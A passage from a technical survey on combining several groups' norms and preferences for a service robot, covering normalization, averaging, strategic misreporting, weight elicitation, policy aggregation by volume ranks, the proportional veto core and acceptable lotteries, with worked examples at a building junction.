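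Demonstrations provide even less. Suppose people choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)-c(a)}$, where the cost now has the same units as the reward. Group A takes the lift and waits, and never crosses the courtyard. If crossing had a cost of 6 for A's members, they would cross on about 1.3 percent of trips, so twenty trips would include no crossing 77 percent of the time. If the cost were 60, they would almost never cross. Twenty trips cannot distinguish these cases. A record with no violations can show that an objection is at least a certain size, but not how much larger it is.

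When people sometimes break a rule, their choices show how much reward they will usually give up to keep it. These amounts could be compared across groups if a unit of reward mattered equally to everyone. But a three-minute detour matters little to a visitor strolling through the building and a great deal to a nurse answering a call, so two groups that accept the same detour to keep a rule may not object equally to breaking it. The recorded choices also don't determine the zero point of a group's costs. Adding 5 to the cost of every action in one state changes none of the group's choices there, but could push every action over the limit.

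### Putting every group on the same scale

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, face the same problem with ethical theories instead of groups. Their agent assigns each theory a credence $C_i$, the probability that it is correct. They point out that maximizing a credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores gives far too much influence to a theory whose scores are in millionths of a unit, because its numbers are larger. They also doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and rule-based ethics have a common scale.

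They propose a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns. If this principle were applied to groups, the weight $C_i$ would be the group's share of influence.

Nash voting, one of Ecoffet and Lehman's two methods, gives each theory the same budget of votes for an episode. At each step, a theory can spend votes for or against any action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The theories learn how to spend their votes by competing with one another. A theory gains nothing by saving votes when little is at stake, because unspent votes are worthless once the episode ends. An action that is no theory's favorite may never win, even if it is the best compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman also found that training often failed to settle on a stable result.

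Their other method, variance voting, removes the strategy. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total score theory $i$ expects if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows the compromise policy, and let $\mu_i(s)$ be the average of these values over the available actions. The method divides by $\sigma_i$, the typical spread of the theory's values across actions, which it calculates over the states the agent visits. The agent then takes the action with the highest total:

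$$\text{total for action } a \;=\; \sum_i \frac{C_i}{\sigma_i}\,\big[\,Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\,\big]$$

Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten, or adding a constant to them, now has no effect. But dividing by the spread is only one way to put groups on an equal footing. The table applies several methods to the costs at the junction, with equal weights, as if the robot faced only this one decision. In each case the robot takes the action with the lowest total:

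| How the designer scales the costs | Robot's action |
|---|---|
| Uses them as recorded | waits |
| Records B's costs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10 | takes the lift |
| Divides each group's costs by its largest cost | crosses the courtyard |
| Divides by each group's spread | waits |
| Divides by each group's spread, after removing the queue | takes the lift |

Dividing by the largest cost makes each group's worst outcome equally bad, and dividing by the spread makes each group's costs vary equally. Both sound fair, but they lead to different actions. More troubling, the last row shows that the choice between waiting and taking the lift depends on whether the designer lists cutting through the queue, which all three groups forbid. That option accounts for much of the spread in A's and C's costs, so removing it magnifies the differences among their remaining costs. The effect should be smaller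 when the spread comes from many states. Ecoffet and Lehman also found that variance voting was more sensitive to irrelevant options than Nash voting.

So normalizing treats the groups as having equally much at stake, without measuring how strongly they object. That is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but a poor assumption if B's members are frail and C's are only impatient. A designer who can't justify any scale may prefer a rule that needs none, such as a vote among whole policies.

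### Averaging when a minority disagrees

Averaging can cause problems even when everyone's preferences are on the same scale. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study the method Noothigattu and colleagues used for self-driving cars, which averages the weights in people's preference models. They find that a minority gets less than its share even when every person's weights have the same overall size.

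The population has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. The minority makes up a fraction $\alpha < 1/2$ of the people. Each group's preferences are a vector of length 1, with one weight for each feature of an outcome. A group compares two options by checking whether the difference between their features points towards or away from the group's preference vector. The options come from a distribution that favors no direction.

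Because every direction is equally likely, the two groups disagree on a fraction $\theta/180$ of all pairs, where $\theta$ is the angle in degrees between their preference vectors. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of the pairs, and at 150 degrees on five sixths.

The averaged vector lies somewhere between the two groups' vectors, at an angle $\varphi$ from the majority's. Feffer and colleagues show that the minority prevails in a fraction $\varphi/\theta$ of contested cases. The angle $\varphi$ follows from ordinary geometry:

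$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\theta}$$

For a 30 percent minority at 90 degrees, $\tan\varphi = 0.3/0.7$, so $\varphi$ is 23.2 degrees and the minority prevails in 23.2/90, or 26 percent, of contested cases. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Angle between the groups' vectors | 10% minority prevails in | 30% minority prevails in | 40% minority prevails in |
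|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 9.7% | 29.6% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 7.0% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 2.3% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

The minority wins a nearly proportional share of contested decisions when the groups almost agree, and a smaller share as they move apart. When the two groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's vector mostly shortens the majority's and hardly turns it. At 180 degrees, the average points in exactly the majority's direction. Greater disagreement also means more contested decisions, so the minority loses a larger share of a larger number. A 30 percent minority loses 37 percent of all decisions at 90 degrees and 73 percent at 150 degrees.

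Still, the minority would do worse under a separate majority vote on each decision, because in this model it would lose every contested case. Averaging is unfair only compared with proportional influence, which is a doubtful standard for prohibitions. A group that considers one kind of act intolerable gains little from winning 30 percent of disputes if it loses the ones about that act.

These results also depend on the assumption that all vectors have length 1. If the 30 percent minority had a vector of length 2, it would prevail in 45 percent of contested cases at 90 degrees and 39 percent at 150. Fixing the length at 1 prevents a group from gaining influence through a longer vector, but it also removes information about how strongly each group objects, which was the designer's reason for using an average.

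### When groups misreport

The results so far assume that groups report their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues then let each group report any vector of length 1 to bring the average as close as possible to its true preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can make the average match its own preferences exactly by shifting its report away from the minority's just enough to cancel the minority's influence.

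The minority has no comparable power. It can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most

$$\sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

which is 25.4 degrees for a 30 percent minority. If the majority stays honest, a strategic minority at 90 degrees therefore raises its share only from 26 to 28 percent. If the majority is strategic too, the minority's share falls to zero.

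An equilibrium is a pair of reports from which neither group gains by changing its own. Feffer and colleagues prove that an equilibrium without randomization exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than 180 degrees minus this maximum turn. For a 30 percent minority, the cutoff is 154.6 degrees. At smaller angles the majority prevails in every contested case, while at larger angles one group always has a reason to change its report. They argue informally that this doesn't require members of a group to conspire, as long as individuals know the group sizes and the direction of the average.

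People can easily misreport their preferences on a questionnaire. Misleading the robot through recorded behavior is harder, because A's members would have to change how they walk through the building for weeks. The result therefore counts more against asking people than against learning from their routine trips. But trips reveal little about how strongly people object, so a designer who wants to weigh objections will probably have to ask.

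The alternatives also have drawbacks. A coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each weight separately, gives people no reason to lie in this model, but the majority wins every contested case even when everyone is honest. The geometric median, which is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors, does not prevent manipulation in general.

Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report is used only if they are picked, and then it alone decides the outcome. A 30 percent minority prevails on average in 30 percent of the cases where the groups disagree, however much their preferences differ. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge the usual objections that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen, which seems wrong for important decisions.

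If the robot picked one of the three groups at random on each trip, then at the junction it would take the lift for A, the corridor for B and the courtyard for C. It would never cut through the queue, because no group would choose that. But, like the maximal lottery over a cycle of preferences, it would break B's prohibitions on two thirds of trips. Picking one group for the robot's whole working life would avoid this alternation by leaving everyone under that group's rules. Random dictatorship suits frequent, minor decisions in which turns can even out, but prohibitions often don't concern such decisions. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can settle real conflicts of value, and recommend giving people ways to discuss them.

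### Asking someone to set the weights

Instead of assuming that groups count equally, a designer can ask a person to judge how their interests compare. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, build a method on this idea for simulated agents. It learns rewards, not prohibitions, so a forbidden action is one with a very low reward. The method has five steps:

1. It learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. A program tries to imitate the expert while a second program tries to tell the imitation from the real thing, and the reward comes from the second program.
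2. It divides each reward function by the total reward that the imitation of that expert earns, so that their sizes are similar.
3. It combines the reward functions with a set of weights and trains the agent on the result. At first it considers all nonnegative weights up to a fixed total size equally likely.
4. It shows an expert two of the agent's runs and asks which is better. It picks a pair for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.
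5. It updates the probabilities of the weights, trains the agent on their new average, and repeats the last two steps.

Peschl and colleagues prove what the finished policy does when training also rewards some randomness. Let $p_i(\tau)$ be the probability that the model of expert $i$ gives to a run $\tau$, and let the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The policy then solves

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, p_i\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_{\tau} \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{p(\tau)}$$

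$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The log-probability of a run under an expert's model is that expert's reward plus terms that don't depend on the policy. Minimizing the weighted divergences is therefore the same as maximizing the weighted reward plus the bonus for randomness.

The divergence becomes infinite if the policy ever does something to which an expert gives zero probability. For a single decision, the solution is a weighted product of the experts' choices:

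$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(a)^{w_i}$$

If any expert with a positive weight never takes an action, that action's product is zero. With absolute prohibitions, weighted rewards therefore give the same result as the union rule, and the size of the weights doesn't matter. With only A and C, the robot would enter the lift, the only action both ever take, but including B makes all four products zero.

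Learned rewards are finite, so in practice the veto is not absolute. Suppose each group does each forbidden thing on 1 percent of its trips and otherwise behaves as the earlier model predicts. With equal weights, the robot waits on 48 percent of trips, takes the lift on 33 percent, crosses the courtyard on 15 percent and cuts through the queue on 3.5 percent. It would cut through the queue more than three times as often as any of the groups, because they disagree about the other options, which makes the queue relatively more acceptable. Peschl and colleagues trained their agents with a bonus for randomness only a quarter as strong as the one assumed here, which would reduce the queue's share to about 0.002 percent of trips.

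The first experiment put an agent and six lost people on a 6-by-6 grid. The agent earned reward for standing at a fire extinguisher and used 50 simulated demonstrations to learn to rescue people. A simulated expert preferred whichever run saved more people and, in a tie, whichever spent more time fighting the fire. After the expert had answered 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for firefighting. An older method that trained one reward model on 1,000 comparisons, without the demonstrations or the task reward, saved almost as many people but scored only 12.3 for firefighting.

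The second experiment more closely resembles the problem of combining constraints from several groups. The agent delivered packages on a 16-by-16 grid containing vases that broke if it stepped on them, dirty tiles, and people who needed help. One simulated demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues varied how much the person answering the questions valued delivering, helping and cleaning. After 25 questions, most of the agents divided their effort in nearly the desired proportions.

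The vase results are the most relevant to prohibitions. Both demonstrators avoided the vases, but agents that put more weight on delivery broke more of them, because the delivery reward ignored vases. A constraint against breaking vases would have held however much the agent valued its deliveries. When Peschl and colleagues removed the delivery reward and always preferred the run that broke more vases, the agent still learned to break fewer, because both remaining rewards discouraged breakage and their weights could not be negative. So an agent can still learn a shared norm when the answers it gets favor violating that norm, but only if every reward in the sum supports it.

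These experiments used simulated people who answered consistently, except in one test that added random errors. Making 10 percent of the answers random clearly worsened the match to the desired proportions. Still, carefully chosen questions with 30 percent random answers gave slightly better results than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

A single expert answers all the questions. At the junction, a member of B would tend to prefer runs where the robot waits, which would raise B's weight, while a manager who wants quick deliveries would probably raise C's. If people from all three groups took turns, the update would treat their disagreement as noise around one true set of weights. The method is therefore a good way to apply someone's judgment about how the groups compare, but it gives no basis for choosing that person. A panel with members from all the groups, who agree on each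 answer before giving it, might be a better choice than any one group.

### From utilitarian to egalitarian

Even when the numbers are comparable, averaging is one of many ways to combine them. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) describe a family of methods in which a single setting, $p$, moves the result between what they call utilitarian and egalitarian. They apply these methods to value systems, each consisting of a person's judgments of actions and priorities among values. Judgments run from −1 to 1, and people can disagree about the same action under the same value, as when wearing black to a funeral shows respect in one culture while another favors white.

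For a single judgment, let $x_i$ be group $i$'s number and $w_i$ its weight. The consensus is the number $x$ that minimizes

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - x|^{p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, the result is the weighted median. With $p=2$, it is the weighted average. As $p$ grows, the largest disagreement dominates, and the result approaches the midpoint between the two most extreme groups. The table applies this to the costs at the junction, with equal weights:

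| Action | p = 1 (median) | p = 2 (average) | p → ∞ (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the courtyard | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Cut through the queue | 8 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Share the lift | 0 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Wait in the corridor | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |

With a limit of 3, the utilitarian end of the family gives the same result as a majority vote, so the robot takes the lift. The label "utilitarian" is misleading for a single judgment because a median ignores how strongly B objects. The egalitarian end forbids the lift and allows the courtyard.

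The egalitarian end makes the consensus equally far from the two extremes, even if this leaves both dissatisfied, whereas the union rule follows the group that objects most. The weights also disappear when $p$ is infinite, as Lera-Leri and colleagues note, so a group of three people counts as much as one of three thousand. A group at one extreme can also move the midpoint by exaggerating. If B claimed a cost of 20 for the lift instead of 10, the midpoint would rise from 5 to 10, while the median would stay at 0.

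A midpoint may represent nobody, so in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let people form several agreements, each within limits on how far its members are willing to move. They tested this on the value systems of 876 participants in an energy policy consultation in a Dutch municipality. Moderate limits produced eight agreements, and the tightest produced 45, many with only one member. People's scores were generally higher than under Lera-Leri and colleagues' methods. The utilitarian consensus gave the widest range of scores, and the egalitarian one gave everyone similar but mostly lower scores for how options relate to values.

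Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since eight agreements can fit people more closely than one. The scores also measure squared distance from a person's own views, which is what the new method minimizes within each group. A municipality could use the eight agreements to design policies for different districts, but a robot that serves everyone in one building can't follow them all at once.

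### Sums or products?

People's own ideas of a fair compromise offer another way to choose a formula. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared two of them. The utilitarian sum adds up each group's benefit, multiplied by the group's size. The Nash product multiplies the benefits together instead. If $u_i$ is group $i$'s benefit and $b_i$ its relative size, it chooses the option with the highest

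$$\prod_i u_i^{\,b_i}$$

In one of their scenarios, three proposals would reduce the cost of a medical visit for three equally large groups:

| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest product. The product penalizes leaving one group with almost nothing, but unlike maximin, it still counts gains for better-off groups.

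Moore and colleagues asked people in the United States which proposal was the "best compromise". The stakes varied across questions and included waiting times, travel times and years of life. When the product and sum formulas gave different answers, 54 percent of responses matched the product and 17 percent matched the sum, while guessing would match each a third of the time. When people were shown charts, 67 to 76 percent of responses matched the product, even with charts designed to make the sum easier to see.

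When both formulas ranked the same proposal highest, people chose it only 42 percent of the time without charts. Many probably found the numbers hard to follow, so the results with charts are better evidence. People also preferred the product to maximin. They preferred it to a sum with a penalty for inequality whenever the two ranked different proposals highest, however large the penalty.

The choice between the sum and the product may rarely matter. They disagreed in 17 percent of scenarios with random benefits, but in only 0.7 percent of 12,600 cases based on Moral Machine data and 1.5 percent of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. Moore and colleagues warn that these rates depend heavily on the numbers used to describe the benefits.

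The product can be used even when the groups' benefits are not measured in a common unit. Multiplying one group's benefits by ten multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Each group still needs a zero point, and the choice of zero point can change the result. Suppose each group in the example already saves $100, and the designer counts total savings instead of new ones. The second proposal then has a product of about 4.1 million and the third about 3.4 million, which reverses their ranking. For a robot, the zero point might be a building without robots, or the worst the robot could do to that group. Demonstrations don't show which of these a group would accept.

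These preferences also may not apply to prohibitions, because every proposal in the study benefited every group and nobody had to accept something they considered wrong. The phrase "best compromise" may have encouraged people to look for equal shares. If breaking a group's prohibition reduces that group's benefit to zero, the product is zero no matter how much the other groups gain. The product then works like the union rule, so at the junction, where every action breaks some group's prohibition, all four products are zero.

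## Choosing among whole policies

A trip can pass a vote at every step even though every group objects to the trip as a whole, as happened with the lift, the corridor and the reading room. Voting on whole policies avoids this, because each group judges all of the robot's actions together. Suppose the robot could also leave its parcel with a porter, which takes longer but breaks no group's norm. A step-by-step vote would still choose the faster trip, because no step draws more than one objection, but all three groups would choose the porter if they compared the two trips in full.

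A robot has far too many policies to rank. With 6 actions in each of 243 states, there are about $10^{189}$ policies even if the robot never acts at random. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids this problem by treating policies as points in space and measuring volumes instead of counting policies.

### Policies as points

A policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure $\rho$, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state. At a single junction, $\rho$ is the share of trips on which the robot takes each action. All three groups forbid the queue, so we can leave it out and describe a policy by its shares for the courtyard, the lift and waiting. These shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle, and the policy at each corner always takes the same action. If the queue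 were included, the possible policies would form a tetrahedron.

With several states, the shares must also fit together, because the robot can only act in a state that it has reached. Let $d_0(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$ and $P(s \mid s',a')$ the probability of moving there after action $a'$ in state $s'$. Then for every state

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

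The left side measures how often the robot is in $s$, and the right side measures how often it starts or arrives there. These conditions are all linear, so the set of possible occupancy measures is a polytope $\mathcal{O}$, a convex shape with flat sides. Dividing each $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ converts a point in $\mathcal{O}$ back into a policy.

Up to a constant factor, group $i$'s expected return from a policy is $J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)R_i(s,a)$, where $R_i$ is the group's reward function. The policies a group likes equally well therefore lie on a flat slice through the polytope, with better ones on one side and worse ones on the other.

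### Ranking by volume

Alamdari and colleagues define a policy's rank for a group as the share of the polytope that the group likes no better:

$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{\rho \in \mathcal{O} : J_i(\rho) \le J_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})}$$

The rank is also the probability that a policy drawn at random from the polytope would be no better for the group than the policy being ranked. Multiplying a group's rewards by ten or adding a constant to them doesn't change how policies compare, so the ranks stay the same. The designer therefore doesn't need a common scale across groups, which weighing objections requires.

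The costs from the previous section can serve as negative rewards. A's costs are 4 for the courtyard, 0 for the lift and 1 for waiting. To rank "always wait" for A, draw a line from the waiting corner to the point on the opposite side where A's cost is also 1, which is a mixture of 25 percent courtyard and 75 percent lift. The policies that are worse for A lie on the courtyard's side of the line and fill 75 percent of the triangle, so waiting has a rank of 75 percent. The same method gives the other ranks:

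| Policy | Rank for A | Rank for B | Rank for C | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross the courtyard | 0% | 60% | 100% | 160% |
| Always take the lift | 100% | 0% | 100% | 200% |
| Always wait | 75% | 100% | 0% | 175% |
| Each a third of the time | 45% | 47% | 44% | 137% |

Familiar voting rules now apply. In approval voting, each group approves every policy whose rank is at least some level $\alpha$, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At a level of 70 percent, A and C approve of always taking the lift, while A and B approve of always waiting, so the two policies tie. At 80 percent, A no longer approves of waiting, so the lift wins. At 100 percent, each group approves only its best policies, and the rule becomes plurality voting.

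The Borda count picks the policy with the highest sum of ranks. No mixture at the junction has a higher sum than the lift's 200 percent, so the robot always takes the lift, which is the worst policy in the triangle for B.

A policy is $q$-quantile fair if its rank is at least $q$ for every group. The designer looks for the policy with the largest $q$, which makes the rank for the worst-off group as high as possible. At the junction, this policy crosses the courtyard on 33.3 percent of trips, takes the lift on 34.3 percent and waits on 32.4 percent. Its rank is 46 percent for every group.

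Several policies often tie under these rules. Alamdari and colleagues then choose the tied policy with the highest total return, so that no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. They rescale each group's returns to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, but here the choice of scale affects only which of the tied policies they choose.

### A guaranteed rank for every group

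Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many groups there are and whatever they want, some policy has a rank of at least $1/e$, or about 37 percent, for all of them. With $\ell$ state-action pairs, the guarantee is

$$q = \left(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\right)^{\ell-1}$$

This is 44 percent for the three actions in the triangle and 42 percent for four actions, and it falls towards 37 percent as the environment grows.

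The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its center of gravity. Grünbaum showed in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. Each group's preferences define such a cut, with the policies the group likes less than the centroid on one side. The same centroid therefore has a rank of at least $1/e$ for every group.

Groups with opposing objections can keep the result at this minimum. Suppose three groups each object to a different one of the three actions and care about nothing else. The robot has to take at least one of the actions a third of the time or more, so the group that objects to that action ranks the policy at 44 percent or lower. In Alamdari and colleagues' example, each group has a favorite action instead, and the centroid does better than the bound.

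The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the policy that achieves it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. At the junction, the centroid is an equal mixture of the three actions. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the centroid can be far from the best available policy, so they search for the largest $q$ instead. The largest $q$ could be 99 percent in some environments, but at the junction the search raises the lowest rank only from 44 to 46 percent.

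### A limited right of veto

The union rule gives each group an unlimited veto, and majority rule gives a minority none. The proportional veto core, which Moulin introduced in 1981, lies in between. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) sums up the principle: a given fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the options. With $n$ voters and $m$ options, a coalition $S$ can veto

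$$v(S) = \left\lceil \frac{m\,|S|}{n} \right\rceil - 1$$

options. It blocks an option if all its members prefer the same $m - v(S)$ options to it. The core consists of every option that no coalition blocks.

Suppose 60 of 100 people rank ten options from 1 to 10, and the other 40 rank them in reverse. Under majority rule, option 1 wins. If each person had an unlimited veto and vetoed the bottom half of their list, nothing would remain. Under the proportional veto, the 40 can block three options and the 60 can block five. The minority blocks options 1 to 3 and the majority blocks 6 to 10, leaving options 4 and 5. The outcome is closer to what the majority wants, but the minority avoids its three least-preferred options.

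The core always contains at least one option and never includes one that more than $n/m$ voters rank last. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with the size of the problem. The core protects small groups only when there are enough options. With four groups and ten actions, each group can veto two actions, so the wheelchair users could keep the robot off the ramp. With ten groups and four actions, no group can veto an action alone, and blocking one takes three groups.

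Requiring a coalition to agree on what it prefers keeps the core from being empty. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives an example in which the core is empty without this requirement. Two voters rank three options in opposite orders, so each vetoes the other's favorite. Together they also veto the middle option, because each prefers a different option to it, and no options remain. Two groups that reject a compromise for opposite reasons have not proposed an alternative, so it makes sense that the standard rule gives them no joint veto.

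A designer can also adjust how much protection minorities get. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, describes a family of veto rules in which an option is harder to veto the more voters place it among their top $k$ choices. A small $k$ favors majorities. When $k$ equals the number of options, every option is equally hard to veto and the rule is the proportional veto. Rossi also lists uses of the proportional veto core outside robotics, including choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

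For whole policies, Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead of counting options, so each of $n$ groups can veto nearly $1/n$ of the polytope. At the junction, if the groups vote on the four single actions, using the rankings from the Borda example, the vetoes eliminate only the queue. If they vote on mixtures instead, each group can block any policy whose rank for it is clearly below a third. Each of the three remaining actions has a rank of zero for some group, so the robot can't take any of them on every trip.

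One way to find a policy in the core is to have the groups take turns removing policies. Each group removes about $1/n$ of the original volume, starting with the policies it likes least among those that remain. If A goes first, B second and C last, the robot crosses the courtyard on about 44 percent of trips, takes the lift on 33 percent and waits on 23 percent. This policy has a rank of 59 percent for C but only 33 percent for A. The last group gets the best of what the others left, so a designer using this procedure should probably draw the order at random.

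### What a computer can find

Exact volumes are hard to compute for large polytopes, but good approximations exist. Given the volumes, the policy with the largest fair quantile is easy to find. The computer picks a value of $q$ and uses a linear program to check whether any policy reaches that rank for every group. It then raises $q$ if one does, lowers $q$ if none does, and checks again.

Approval voting is harder. If the approval level is $1/e$ or lower, some policy has every group's approval, and an algorithm can find it efficiently. For approval levels above 7/8, Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard. For plurality, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation in general unless P = NP.

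The proof for plurality turns a known hard problem about networks into a problem about policies. Suppose some pairs of groups disagree, and each such pair has its own state where the two groups want different actions. A policy is best for a group only if it always takes that group's preferred action. One policy can therefore be best for several groups only if no two of them disagree. Finding the largest such set of groups is the maximum independent set problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

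Alamdari and colleagues suspect that the Borda count is equally hard, but the question remains open. They show that any $q$-quantile fair policy achieves at least a fraction $q$ of the highest possible Borda score, so quantile fairness is also a fallback for the Borda count. These hardness results concern the worst cases. With 243 states, 6 actions and 10 groups, standard optimization software ran each voting rule in under ten minutes, though sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the ranks took up to two hours.

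### The warehouse experiment

In the experiment, an inspector watches over five warehouses. Each warehouse is in a normal, risky or incident state, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations. At each step, the inspector can check one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. Neglected warehouses tend to get worse. Simulated agents represent the groups. Each agent cares about certain warehouses and loses between 100 and 250 points, multiplied by a personal scale factor, when one of them has an incident that the inspector isn't attending to. Each check subtracts one point.

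Alamdari and colleagues compared the voting rules with a utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of returns, and an egalitarian rule, which puts the worst-off agent first. They rescaled each agent's return to run from 0 to 1 before judging the results by two measures. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, which ranks outcomes in the same way as the Nash product. The table gives averages over ten random instances:

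| Rule | Gini index, 5 agents with one warehouse each | Nash welfare, same 5 agents | Gini index, 10 agents with random sets of warehouses | Nash welfare, same 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval at 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
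| Largest fair quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The utilitarian rule did badly because it almost ignored one agent. The largest fair quantile gave the most equal results in both settings. With ten agents, its Nash welfare was slightly lower than the Borda count's, but the difference is about the size of the statistical error. Plurality, which is not in the table, served one agent perfectly and ignored nearly all the others.

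The comparison favors the voting rules because the experiment gave the agents arbitrary scale factors, which distort a sum of raw returns. The experiment did not include a sum of rescaled returns, which would have been a fairer alternative to compare against.

### Why ranks don't protect prohibitions

Incidents in the warehouses lowered the score, but no agent treated anything as forbidden. This matters at the junction, where the fair mixture has the same rank for A, B and C but breaks A's prohibitions on a third of trips, B's on two thirds and C's on nearly a third.

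A limited veto can't fix this, because the policies that never take a given action have no volume. In the triangle, the policies that never cross the courtyard make up one side, which has no area. If A objects only to the courtyard, a veto over a third of the triangle lets A rule out policies that cross on more than 42 percent of trips. To keep crossings below 1 percent of trips, A would have to veto 98 percent of the triangle.

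In large environments, a policy can also rank high while violating a norm often. Suppose the robot passes 100 junctions equally often, and at each it either takes a lift or waits. Most random policies take the lift close to 50 percent of the time overall, because the differences between junctions average out. A policy that takes the lift 45 percent of the time is then better for B than about 96 percent of all policies, though B would hardly think it respects the norm.

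The ranks also depend on how the designer lists the actions, as they do in the ordinary Borda count. If the designer lists two paths across the courtyard instead of one, policies that cross it make up more of the policy space. The policy with the largest fair quantile then crosses on 53 percent of trips instead of 33 percent, even though no group's views have changed.

Ranks still require accurate rewards. They ignore the overall scale of a group's rewards but depend on how bad the group finds one action compared with another. If the lift's penalty for B is 60 instead of 10, and B's other penalties are unchanged, the courtyard's rank for B rises from 60 to 93 percent. Records of B's behavior usually can't distinguish these cases, but Alamdari and colleagues assume the designer has recovered each group's rewards accurately. They also assume a known environment, and they say that problems with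 more than thousands of agents, states or actions need better algorithms.

A designer can protect outright prohibitions by removing forbidden actions before the vote, as happened here with the queue. The same method works for votes over learned models.

Finally, an occupancy measure records how often things happen but not always which ones happen on the same trip. One policy might break A's norm on half of its trips and B's on the other half, while another breaks both norms on half of its trips and neither on the rest. If the state doesn't record what happened earlier, the two policies can have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same ranks, though only the second makes trips that both groups accept.

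*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) avoids this problem for a language model that writes a statement on behalf of several people. The method first chooses probabilities for complete statements by maximizing the product of people's expected utilities, then works out the probability of each next word from these. A robot could do the same with trips. Suppose it should take the lift and then wait on 50 percent of trips, take the lift and then cut through the reading room on 25 percent, and cross the courtyard on 25 percent. It enters the lift with probability 0.75 and, once upstairs, waits with probability 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. However, the computer has to evaluate every complete trip on its list, and long journeys allow a great many.

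### Mixtures that everyone accepts

A voting rule always returns a policy, even if some groups consider it unacceptable. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, ask instead whether any policy meets everyone's minimum standard. Their motivating example is the approval of AI systems before release, where one failed check can stop a launch. Sending most requests to a powerful version of a system and the rest to a safer one might satisfy every reviewer, even if no single version does.

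In their model, a lottery gives each option $j$ a probability $x_j$. Stakeholder $i$ values option $j$ at $u_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, and accepts the lottery if its expected value reaches the stakeholder's threshold $\tau_i$:

$$\sum_j x_j\,u_{ij} \ge \tau_i$$

No comparison between stakeholders is necessary, because each one uses a private scale and threshold. Choo and colleagues give an example with three options:

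| Stakeholder | Value of option 1 | Value of option 2 | Value of option 3 | Minimum | Value of the mixture (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

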